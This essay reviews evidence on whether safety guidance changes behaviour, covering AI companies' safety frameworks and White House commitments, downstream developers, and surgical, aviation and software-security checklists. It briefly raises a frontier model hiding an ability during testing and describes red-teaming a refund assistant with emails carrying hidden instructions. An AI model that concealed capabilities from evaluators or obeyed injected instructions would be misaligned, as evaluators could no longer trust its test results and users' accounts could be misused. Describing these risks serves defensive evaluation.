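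Frameworks are harder to count than they were in December 2025, because companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. That month, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR lists in nine versions, from v1.0 to v3.4. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, expressly designed to match the three state laws, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but judged that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

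### How much the twelve frameworks promise

SaferAI's assessment gives the most detailed account of what is in these documents. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A typical criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area of risk, for instance as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it partly addresses it, and so on up to 100%. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and the four areas equally. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed every score.

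Anthropic ranked first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and expected low marks from such a young field, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That score is a better guide to what companies could do now.

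The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company scores 75% and the median is 20%. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI and Naver describe board oversight, and Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches. Any of the other companies could copy these arrangements immediately. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company scores only 39%. Nobody has worked out how to do much of this analysis, so guidance cannot yet spread it. No framework states what probability of severe harm the company would find unacceptable, and none sets a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks.

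SaferAI has an interest in the results because it helped write G42's framework, which finished third. It discloses this. G42's framework also contains some of the provisions that raise the 54% figure. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that then led in capability. The leaders may be able to learn from these companies, or these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because fewer people will hold them to those promises.

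Many of the low marks come from wording. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", and most frameworks use the weaker kind of phrase for the biggest decisions, such as pausing development. OpenAI's leadership keeps the right to accept any remaining risk. Several companies also measure risk against their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had a similarly capable model without equivalent protection. If one company relaxes its standard, the standard for the others can fall too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage without making the world much safer. That is probably true of a single company acting alone, but it is also a reason for companies to agree on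 a common minimum.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both revisions loosened some commitments:

| Framework | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside teams will test the safeguards | Outside teams may receive unredacted versions of xAI's publications |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI may notify law enforcement |
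| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

xAI had also put capability thresholds in a draft. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. The timing looks bad, but Stelling and colleagues are careful about motives. A company may drop a threshold because it was badly chosen, or simplify a document while improving what it does in private. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell. Anthropic did publish its reasons when version 3 of its policy removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Readers could then argue with the decision, though the promise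 was gone all the same.

The assessment grades companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. A company would score well for a fine framework it had no intention of following, and badly for a short one even if its safety habits were strict. The assessment also doesn't judge the quality of what a framework contains, so a company earns marks for including a danger threshold even if it is far too high. Other rankings that look beyond the frameworks reach different results. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

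### Promises to the White House

A study of earlier promises comes closer to showing what companies do. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having testers attack their models (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do.

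Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the original text. They looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled these disagreements. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments include broad promises, such as "protecting children".

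The average score was 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Every company had published something about its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. None had done enough to help citizens understand the technology.

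Some of these figures need adjusting. Watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated content got the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly received the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. For the security of model weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has no points for security in the summary but full marks in the detailed table. Security was the weakest area on either figure. Secrecy can explain part of the low score, since describing defences in detail may help a thief.

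The method can be too harsh on companies that keep good practices private, but it can also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium.

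Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The Forum publishes reports meant to help its members keep such commitments, but the gap may have other causes, since the members are also among the richest companies and build the most capable models, which the commitments were about. Wang and colleagues also found that the companies that signed first did better (69%) than those that signed two months later (45%). The Forum's members account for that whole difference. The only early signatory outside the Forum, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made companies behave better.

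### Developers who build on other companies' models

Downstream developers, like the four engineers with their refund assistant, don't make promises at summits or appear in rankings. Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each, surveyed another 86, and compared the answers with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. They recruited 13 of the interviewees by writing to 667 users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other five through their own contacts.

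Developers were highly aware of safety concerns. In the survey, 97% rated unsafe content in the data used to adapt a model as a very or extremely important concern, and at least 78% said the same of every other concern listed. These percentages probably overstate how much the respondents care, since few people will tell a researcher that harmful output is unimportant. The interviews are better evidence because the researchers asked open questions, and 13 of the 18 developers brought up harmful, biased or inappropriate output themselves.

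Participants' practices varied a good deal. Fourteen tested their model's safety, but some only typed in a few questions and read the replies, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. One participant's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team relied on a verbal agreement that devices with sensitive data would stay in the office.

Safety practice was weakest before developers wrote any code. Only five interviewees described checking safety information about a model before choosing it, three described looking at what was in the datasets, and three described considering which subjects might be sensitive for their users. Eight relied on the company behind the model to have followed good practice. The survey, which had a larger sample, didn't cover these early checks because Gao and colleagues kept it short by asking only about practices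 that at least half the interviewees had mentioned. Some interviewees may also have made such checks without thinking to mention them.

Early checks matter because a team decides early on what its product is for. About 31% of the incidents involved people using a system in unintended ways or relying on it too much, for instance by letting software decide whom to dismiss. Survey respondents rated this concern the least important of eight, although 81% still called it very or extremely important. The interviewees didn't build the systems in the database, so the comparison can only suggest where developers pay too little attention.

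In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed that safety policies were hard to interpret. One interviewee's employer banned "untrusted" third-party libraries without clearly defining the term, so developers sometimes had to decide for themselves what it covered. Respondents complained even more strongly about poor documentation from the makers of models and datasets, and about not having enough people. Another interviewee's team had no AI safety specialist.

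Gao and colleagues conclude that research and regulation are abundant but reach developers in scattered pieces or as principles without specific actions. They recommend an evolving checklist of specific actions for each stage of development, especially for small companies and open-source projects. This would help at the early stage, where some teams might need only a short reminder to read a model's documentation. It would do less for the team with the banned libraries, which already had a rule from its employer but lacked a way to judge which libraries the rule covered.

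### Whether guidance caused the adoption

Neither company assessment can show that guidance changed what companies did. Stelling and colleagues compare documents, and Wang and colleagues have no record of how the sixteen companies behaved before they signed. Wang and colleagues also used an AI search tool to find extra evidence, including anything relevant a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so an action could count towards a promise the company made months later. They recommend that future signatories publish a report within six months of signing, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

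Companies also help to write guidance, so when a company's practice matches a recommendation, either one may have led to the other. A company whose existing practice became a recommendation will score well on it without changing anything.

The timing of the frameworks offers somewhat better evidence. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and sixteen months later there were twelve. The Seoul promise probably contributed, because signatories committed to producing this kind of document and most did. But the EU's rules and then California's bill were taking shape over the same months, and some companies may have published with those in mind. Law was most clearly a cause of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company designed to fit the state laws. That doesn't show whether OpenAI then tested its models differently. Researchers who study organisations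 call a gap between policy and practice *decoupling*.

Medical researchers test more directly whether guidance works. They randomly choose which clinics receive a guideline in a particular form, such as a printed summary or a reminder during appointments. The other clinics carry on as usual or get the guideline in a different form. The researchers then check patients' records in both groups to see how many people received the recommended care. They assign whole clinics because advice meant for one doctor would soon reach the others who work there.

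The comparison group shows how many doctors would have done what the guideline recommends without receiving it. Suppose an intermediary sent a one-page list of precautions to 100 small software teams, chosen at random from 200, and 60 of them then restricted what their AI agents could do. If 50 of the other 100 teams did the same, the list would have changed the behaviour of only about ten of the teams that received it. All the adoption figures from AI companies are like the 60, and nobody has measured how many developers would have adopted the same practices without the guidance.

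Such a trial is feasible for downstream developers, who are numerous and mostly don't know one another. It would work badly for frontier developers, because there are only a dozen or so and they read each other's policies closely. Outsiders would instead have to record what each frontier company does before a new rule takes effect and again afterwards. Illinois's yearly audits could provide this record if auditors examine how companies test and protect their models, as well as whether the paperwork exists.

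## What checklists achieved in medicine and aviation

Hospitals can count how many patients die before and after they introduce a checklist, so surgery offers some of the best evidence on whether a short list makes dangerous work safer. The death rate fell by almost half in eight hospitals that introduced a surgical checklist with training and outside support, but it barely changed in 101 hospitals that introduced one because their government was going to publish how often they used it. Researchers who watched operations and flights found that people often complete a checklist without carrying out the steps it lists, which may explain part of the difference.

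### How a checklist can help

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room.

Some items are simple reminders. For instance, the team confirms that the patient received antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. Surgeons know this prevents infections, but on a busy day each person in the room can assume somebody else gave them.

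The checklist also makes everyone stop before the first cut. The surgeon has to say how much blood the patient may lose, so the anaesthetist can prepare. Otherwise, this information might not come out until halfway through the operation.

Surgical checklists give junior staff a reason to speak. Everyone gives their name and role, and the nurses have a turn to raise concerns about equipment or sterility. A nurse who doubts that the team has the correct knee can ask more easily when the list requires the question than when she has to challenge a surgeon unprompted.

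Finally, a list makes omissions visible. If nobody reports the sponge count at the end of an operation, the rest of the team can notice that it is missing. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) cites estimates from nuclear power plants that operators miss about one item in 100 when the list gives them no way to mark items off, and about three in 1,000 when it does.

Two of these benefits depend on other people. An engineer working alone who reads a list of AI risks is reminded of them and may pause, but has no colleague to notice when an item goes unanswered.

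### Eight hospitals and a large fall in deaths

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded deaths and major complications among 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, following each patient until they went home or 30 days had passed. Each hospital had a local leader and a full-time data collector. The researchers sent a training video, held a conference call with each local team and visited every site.

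Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The death counts were small, roughly 56 before and 32 after. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, but the fall was statistically significant at only three, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance.

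The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. The researchers tracked six of the steps on the list, including antibiotics, the sponge count and confirmation of the patient's identity. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. At one lower-income hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infection fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A reminder should produce gains like these, but three of the eight hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward.

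The only high-income hospital with a significant fall in complications doesn't fit this explanation. Its teams carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how consistently teams held them. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the *Hawthorne effect*).

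Haynes and colleagues found that the results did not depend on having a study observer in the room. But teams without an observer also knew about the study, and that knowledge may still have affected the results. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some operating rooms because staff would have carried it from one room to the next. They kept the study under a year to limit the influence of general improvements in surgery.

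### 101 hospitals and no clear change

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Most hospitals introduced a Canadian version. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after.

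| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who went home the same day | About 10% | About 61% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of the results | Trained data collectors and clinical staff | Administrative health records |

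The Ontario patients were at much lower risk to begin with. About a fifth of the operations were on eyes, and few people die after eye surgery with or without a checklist. Administrative records are also a poor way to find complications, as Urbach and colleagues acknowledge, though they are reliable for deaths.

Another possible explanation is low *statistical power*, meaning the study had little chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Urbach and colleagues argue that this can't explain their result because they had more than 200,000 operations. That is true for an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals. Their best estimate was that the odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The study therefore rules out a halving of deaths in Ontario, but not a 10% fall.

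By a rough calculation that ignores differences between hospitals, a study of this size has about a 99% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths but only about a 50% chance of detecting a 10% fall. A 10% fall would have meant seven fewer deaths in every 10,000 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes of talking.

Defenders of the checklist doubted that Ontario's teams had really used it. Hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but no rule required them to train their teams first. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape questioned these figures in an editorial accompanying the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Longwoods, a Canadian publisher, carried an angrier reply. Its authors, one of whom had helped to introduce the checklist in every province, objected to the study's methods and conclusions and feared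 that publishing it would harm patients.

Urbach and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that poor use of the list may explain their result, but point out that Ontario introduced it much as the WHO recommends, and that 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. This is a strong reply. If a checklist works only with more support than most hospitals will provide, a government that orders every hospital to use it should expect a smaller benefit than the original study found.

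They also suspect *publication bias*, in which successes reach journals more often than failures. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the list, and any of them could have published a convincing success story on its own, but three others had significantly more complications.

Later studies of surgical checklists have had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. One American programme in that review combined the checklist with team training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell by about half, but overall deaths did not fall. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms. Patients who didn't have surgery showed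 no similar improvement, so a general trend in Scottish health care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the fall in deaths can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

The quality of care before a hospital adopts the checklist probably matters too. In *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016) found almost 30% lower odds of death at a Chilean hospital after it adopted the list, and they argue that the gain depends on this starting standard. This fits the results from the eight hospitals, where deaths fell most in the poorer countries. On balance, the list probably prevents some deaths, but a well-run hospital that adopts it without much support shouldn't expect to halve its death rate.

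### A narrower task in Michigan

A Michigan programme led by the doctor Peter Pronovost had a larger effect on a single kind of harm, infections from the tubes (catheters) that hospitals leave in patients' veins. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the main result, a fall in the average rate from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (One patient with a catheter for one day is one catheter-day.) A unit that always had ten such patients would have gone from an infection about every 13 days to one about every 71.

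This is another before-and-after comparison, so the programme may not have caused the entire fall. Still, the task suited a checklist unusually well, because staff knew how these infections start and could see within months whether the rate was falling. Deaths after surgery have many more causes, several of which no checklist can affect.

The Incidental Economist traces Ontario's checklist mandate to Pronovost's success in Michigan, whereas Urbach and colleagues emphasise the WHO study. If the Michigan result did influence the ministry, it came from a different checklist that addressed a more specific problem.

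### Paperwork and what observers saw

Ontario published its *recorded compliance*, the share of required items that the paperwork lists as done. It had no measure of *fidelity*, the share that observers see people do as intended.

In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, most health professionals said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently. Several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) report that observers at a children's hospital watched for 13 checklist items and found that teams typically carried out only four. The paper attributes this to the way the hospital had introduced the list.

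*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations from ten hospitals in Colorado, where hospitals had reported that checklists were standard practice. Only 71% of observers reported that doctors took an active part. Compliance was poor at every hospital for the expected length of the operation, the likely blood loss and the anaesthetist's concerns. These items require someone to think about the particular patient, so they may be among the most valuable on the list. They are also the easiest to skip, because there is no visible sign in the room that the conversation didn't happen.

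People may behave better when observed, so true fidelity could be lower than these studies suggest. But an observer may miss a step that a nurse completed silently. *City-Wide Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012) describes 121 pre-incision pauses in Wichita, in which only one team referred directly to the checklist on the wall. The other teams may have remembered many of the items, but reciting a list from memory doesn't remind people of items they have forgotten.

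Fidelity seems to predict problems better than recorded use. Periop Leader, a publication for operating-room managers, summarises a study of 591 operations, 110 of which had delays, mostly because equipment was missing or broken. Teams had gone through about 96% of the items whether or not a delay followed. Fidelity was 77.1% in the operations with delays and 80.5% in the others. The difference is small, and poor use of the list may not have caused the delays, since a rushed team might both neglect the list and forget the equipment.

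**How low fidelity hides a real effect.** Suppose that 10 patients in every 1,000 die when a team skips a checklist, and 7 in every 1,000 when a team uses it fully. The list then prevents 30% of deaths. Paperwork shows that teams use it in 98% of operations, but they use it fully in only 40%. The death rate per 1,000 operations will be:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8

Deaths have fallen by 12%. Someone who trusted the paperwork would have expected about 29%, and might decide that the list hardly works.

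The visible effect shrinks again if some teams were already doing the same things. If 20% of operations had included every step before anyone introduced the list, the earlier death rate would have been 9.4 per 1,000, and the fall to 8.8 would be only 6%. In general, if *e* is the share of deaths that full use prevents, and fidelity rises from *a* to *b*, the fall in the death rate is:

*e*(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *ea*)

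A study as large as Ontario's would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the 12% fall and about a one-in-four chance of detecting the 6% one. Ontario's result is compatible with either fall, and also with no effect. Without a measure of how closely teams followed the checklist, nobody can tell whether it was weak or was a good one that teams ignored.

The calculation assumes that a half-finished checklist is worthless and that teams skip it at random. The second assumption is doubtful. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death in those operations were 77% lower than before the mandate, but they were 57% higher than before where teams didn't complete the list at all. Skipping a list is unlikely to be that deadly. Teams probably skip it when a patient arrives close to death and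 there is no time to talk.

Hospitals can get staff to use checklists more often. The patient-safety organisation ECRI (2014) describes a children's hospital that went from using its surgical checklist in 30% of operations to 96% in two years. The hospital let staff adapt the list, clarified its terms and specified how to go through it. Managers had previously expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never defined their role. ECRI (2016) also links better adherence at a children's hospital to more "good catches", which are errors stopped before they hurt a patient. This is encouraging, but staff who take a checklist seriously may also report more of the errors they catch.

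*Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists*, by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, describes a voluntary programme in South Carolina that aimed to change behaviour, which took far more work than sending out a list. The programme had twelve parts, and each hospital formed a team of clinical and executive leaders.

### What pilots' checklists add

Aviation offers little evidence of how many lives checklists save, because regulators have required them for decades and there are no airlines without them to compare against. It offers much better evidence of how experienced people use them every day.

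Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Some crews ran the checklist from memory. One pilot would touch the card without taking it out of its slot. Others answered as soon as they heard an item, without looking at the control. Many pilots said they had at some time looked at a wrong setting and seen the right one, because they had seen the right one on every earlier flight.

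Degani and Wiener proposed 16 guidelines for designing and using checklists, several of which follow from these habits. A pilot should answer with the actual setting, such as the angle of the wing flaps, because anyone can say "checked" without looking. Items that could cause a crash if missed should come early, before an interruption is likely. Any of those settings that new information could change before take-off should also appear on a second list. Designers should divide long lists into shorter ones, and the last item on each should state that the list is complete, since a paper card can't show whether anyone finished it.

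These principles carry over easily to AI development. A developer's checklist could ask for the largest refund the assistant can issue, instead of asking whether there is a limit. But Degani and Wiener derived their guidelines from observation, interviews and accident reports, and did not test whether crews with redesigned lists made fewer mistakes. They also warn that some guidelines conflict. For example, putting dangerous items first can disrupt an order that follows the cockpit's layout. In most such cases, they would put the dangerous items first.

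Twenty years later, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reported on 60 flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit and noted every departure from procedure, however minor. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight, and 194 of the 899 involved checklists. Crews had many chances to err, since one airline's checklists contained 197 items and responses for a single flight, and a crew could get each one wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews erred on well under 1% of opportunities.

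Crews caught or discussed only 18% of the deviations. In the 31 flights that the researchers examined for consequences, 89% of deviations had no discernible result, while 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or an unstable approach to landing. This may help explain why deviating became a habit. In 140 cases, crews were late to call out that they were 1,000 feet from their target altitude or didn't call it out at all, and the autopilot levelled off correctly anyway. A pilot learns from this to see the call as unnecessary, but it is needed when somebody has entered the wrong altitude.

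On many checklists, pilots first set the controls from memory and then use the list to verify them, which gives them two chances to get each setting right. In the most common deviation, some crews did both at once, setting each control as they read its name, so they completed the checklist but lost the second chance. A software team that first opens a security checklist on release day is in the same position, because working through the list is its first attempt at security and nothing checks that work afterward.

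Giving junior crew permission to speak up doesn't remove the effect of rank. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations. First officers caught or challenged only 12.1%, although monitoring the captain was part of their job.

Checklists sometimes fail along with other safeguards. In 2005, pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch in their preflight procedures and again in two checklists. They then misread the warning and climbed until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people aboard died. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew had forgotten a critical task and the checklist didn't catch it.

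Emergency checklists are harder to write. Burian found in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* that many of the developers' expectations about how crews would use them didn't match real emergencies. But many airlines give pilots something that most readers of AI guidance lack, an "expanded checklist" that goes through the steps on the cockpit card in more detail. Pilots study it in training and aren't meant to consult it in flight. The card can be short because they have already learned what it leaves out.

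### Which conditions AI development meets

Checklists did best where people faced a known hazard, repeated the same task, were trained in it and could see the results. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each one matters is uncertain. The conditions are still a reasonable guide to where a checklist for AI developers is likely to work.

Staff in Michigan knew how catheters cause infections. Developers of AI products also understand some hazards fairly well, including prompt injection, excessive permissions and leaked customer data. Frontier developers know how thieves might steal a model's weights, but they are much less sure what a new model could do or whether it would hide an ability during a test. A checklist can tell them to investigate these possibilities, but it can't specify everything they should look for.

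Downstream developers repeat tasks such as updating a product, adding a tool or changing what an assistant may access. Evaluation teams also repeat many steps, such as confirming that a test environment is isolated. Deciding whether to release a frontier model is less repetitive, because each model may have abilities the last one lacked. Checks that worked for a model that only answers questions may miss the main risks of one that works unsupervised for a day.

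Checklists in medicine and aviation rely on trained users. Specialists at frontier AI companies often have the relevant training, but many downstream developers don't. One team interviewed by Gao and colleagues, for example, had no safety specialist. Surgeons already know why they count sponges, but an engineer who doesn't know how an attack works has to learn it from the checklist, and a one-line item seldom explains enough.

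AI developers can test some precautions and see the results themselves. The four engineers with the refund assistant could send it 200 emails containing hidden instructions, count how many it obeys, restrict its permissions and send them again. They would know by the end of the day whether the restriction had helped. A frontier developer can't run the same kind of test for a catastrophe that has never happened, and its substitute measures can mislead, since a low test score may only reflect poor elicitation.

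## Checklists tested on software developers, AI researchers and AI agents

Some experiments on software developers have a randomly chosen comparison group, unlike the eight-hospital and Ontario studies. These experiments therefore show more clearly whether written guidance caused a difference. But they measure less serious outcomes than deaths, mostly what people notice or say they would do in a short exercise.

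### A security checklist and a plain request

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registers users for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. When the database returned an error, the program copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

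The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group reviewed the code with no special instructions. Another learned that the review was about security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same information and a checklist. One used a 22-item version of OWASP's 78-item list for code reviewers, and the other used a list of only the seven items that applied to this code.

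| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same request, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same request, with the 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but the count beside it is 28 of 41 people, which is 68%.)

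Asking people to look for security problems greatly increased how many they found, and neither checklist clearly added to that. Counting both flaws together, participants found 12% without the request and 54% with it, or about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues report an eightfold effect because they compare odds (the number of successes for each failure).

Asking for security seems to help people who write code as well. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 40 computer science students wrote a program that stored passwords. None of the 20 whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords safely. Of the 20 whose instructions asked for a secure program, 12 added some protection.

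The checklists may still have helped a little. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily detect the effect of the request but not a modest additional effect from a checklist. By a rough calculation, the true effect of adding a checklist could be anywhere from 20 percentage points worse to 20 points better.

Everyone who had a checklist had also been asked to think about security, so the experiment doesn't show how a checklist affects a team that hasn't been asked. It might help such a team a good deal, simply by reminding them to think about security. For example, the OWASP summary could help the four engineers mainly by making them spend an afternoon thinking about attacks.

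Participants' explanations suggest why the checklists added so little. Among people with no special instructions, the most common reason for missing the logged password was that they had focused on something other than security. One who missed the weak algorithm assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". Asking people to consider security can fix this kind of problem. But most of the people who had a checklist and still missed the weak algorithm said they lacked the knowledge. One had considered MD5 a good choice, and a person who believes that will confidently approve the algorithm even when a checklist item says to check it.

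A few people instead used the checklist as a prompt to look things up. One searched the web to find out how strong MD5 was. Prompting a search like this is probably the most that one line of a checklist can do for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

Of the 76 people given a checklist, 32 said it had helped them, but the checklist groups did no better overall than the group given only the request. Intermediaries that ask readers whether their guidance was useful will probably also get overly favorable answers.

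The people who finished the experiment were probably more diligent than ordinary reviewers. Of the 522 who opened it, 357 left before the end, and the researchers removed 15 more through checks such as whether they had skipped every checklist item. The software also warned participants about unanswered items. Neglect of the checklist is therefore a less likely explanation than it was in Ontario, though a few people admitted ignoring it or reading it only after their review.

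Finding flaws in an exercise does not show that developers will release safer software. The closest evidence on finished systems is a study by Smarjov, which Braz and colleagues summarise. It covered HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report vulnerabilities to companies. These researchers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability in software whose developers had not followed OWASP's checklist. The comparison was observational, and companies that follow a security checklist probably take other precautions too. The result doesn't contradict the experiment on reviewers, because these developers used the checklist while building the software, when an item could still change the design.

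### A code of ethics

Some guidance asks developers to weigh their duties rather than look for flaws. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM's code was the backbone, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

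Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers posted online. In one, the developer could copy company data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. The result was the same without the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's description.

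The samples were again too small to rule out modest effects. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose a particular action, against 50% of those without it. A gap that large is unsurprising among 22 comparisons even if the code has no effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. However, a real effect could also produce such a gap.

The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics. As with the security checklists, the experiment measured what the document added to a general request, and it added little or nothing. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and it gave them two options where a real developer would have several. A code might be more useful to a developer who wants to refuse an order than it was to these participants, because a manager may respect a published rule more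 than a personal objection.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run cleanly only during official tests. Among the professionals, 43% of those given the code of ethics and 38% of those not given it said they would build the software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had said they would build it, and the students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar cases may influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but the students weren't randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may be less willing to cheat in the first place.

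### What practitioners wanted from a fairness checklist

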